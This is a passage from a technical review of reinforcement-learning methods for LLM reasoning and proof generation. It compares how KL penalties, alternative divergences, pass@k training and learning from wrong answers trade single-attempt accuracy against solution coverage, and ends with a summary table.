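Changing only α moved the model from high coverage to high single-attempt accuracy, which is good evidence that the choice of divergence matters. It doesn't show why, and Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the two divergences favour different final models or lead training along different paths. The variety of lemmas in the proofs, measured as entropy, also fell from 4.14 in the base model to 2.60 with GRPO, but only to 3.87 at α = 0.25.

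The row for α = 0 matters most for self-training because that version has the same goal as RFT but samples new answers from the current model. This version raised pass@1 by 6.5 points with no sign of lost coverage.

Each of the 200 problems is worth half a percentage point. GRPO's loss of 11 problems is probably real, but the net gain of four at α = 0.25 could easily be chance. Even if the model had gained four problems and lost none, four changes that were equally likely to be gains or losses would all go in the same direction an eighth of the time.

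The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair either, because the reward for unlikely answers and the training on pass@k used 32 answers per problem, while GRPO and the adjustable divergence used four. A larger group is more likely to include rare solutions, so the group size may explain some of the coverage that the first two methods preserved.

The strong KL penalty preserved coverage with groups of four but removed most of GRPO's gain in pass@1. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small KL penalty lowered pass@128. The two experiments differed in penalty strength, base model and task, so they don't show what the penalty does in general.

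### Training directly on pass@k

If the aim is to solve a problem within k attempts, a developer can reward the whole set of attempts when at least one is correct. Walder and Karkhanis, among others, proposed optimizing pass@k in 2025. For a single problem, this multiplies the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning by the factor k(1 − p)^(k − 1) from the previous section, so it changes only how much each problem counts. With k = 32, the factor is about 23 for a problem with a success probability of 0.01, 1.2 for one at 0.1, and nearly zero for one at 0.5.

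This also underlies the objection that pass@k is better for diagnosing narrowing than for training. Within a problem, the objective doesn't reward a rare route more than a common one. It gives no signal when every sample fails, which is when a new approach is most needed. It also stops improving reliability on problems the model already solves half the time. The results in the table fit this last point, since pass@1 rose by only 0.6 points. Such a small gain may be acceptable for a system that will always have a proof checker and hundreds of attempts.

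### Learning mainly from wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues studied training that makes wrong answers less likely. Such training could preserve variety because it doesn't reinforce particular correct answers.

With unlimited samples and very small steps, however, weighting correct answers +1 and wrong ones 0 has the same effect as weighting them 0 and −1. The second scheme only subtracts 1 from every weight, and adding a constant to all the weights has no effect on average. Any advantage of one scheme over the other must therefore come from limited batches or larger steps.

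In the earlier example, the batch contains the common route A five times, a wrong answer three times, and the rarer route B not at all. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a small step that rewards only the correct answers in the batch lowers B's probability from 0.100 to 0.089. A step of the same size that penalizes only the wrong answers raises it to 0.101. Both steps make the model more accurate, but the first reduces the probability of a correct route that the batch missed.

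In the experiment described in the previous section, training only on problems with no correct sample raised pass@256. This is some evidence that training on wrong answers helps preserve the range of solutions, but the experiment also changed which problems the model trained on, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

### The methods compared

The table groups methods by the kind of training in which they were tested. Only *DIVE* measured its method's effect over several rounds of self-training. For the RLVR methods, differences are from GRPO without a KL penalty in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment, unless the table gives another comparison.

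| Method | Cause it addresses | Tested on | Effect on pass@1 | Effect at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling different approaches | Independent samples repeat the usual approach | One round of RFT | About 1 point below the base model on all held-out problems (Qwen) | pass@64 6.6 to 7.7 points above the base model |
| Keeping old answers and selecting for variety | Early rounds lose solutions for good | Up to six rounds of self-training on answer pairs | 0.3 to 1.2 points above ordinary self-training | Between 2 points lower and 3 points higher at 50 attempts |
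| Averaging early and late weights | Late training moves the weights too far | Supervised training on supplied solutions | Above the late checkpoint | Above the early checkpoint |
| Averaging in Goedel-Prover-V2 | Same | Expert iteration and reinforcement learning | Falls as the base model's share grows | pass@32 highest with an intermediate mixture |
| Strong KL penalty | The model drifts from its base model | RLVR | 9.3 points lower | pass@256 6 points higher |
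| Reward for unlikely answers | Updates neglect rare correct answers | RLVR | 2.3 points lower | pass@256 5 points higher |
| Adjustable divergence, α = 0.25 | The objective barely penalizes lost routes | RLVR | 8 points lower | pass@256 7.5 points higher |
| Direct training on pass@k | Training concentrates on problems already solved | RLVR | 14.1 points lower | pass@256 6.5 points higher |
| Learning only from groups of wrong answers | Rewards strengthen solutions that are already common | RLVR | Unclear | pass@256 above the base model on two benchmarks |
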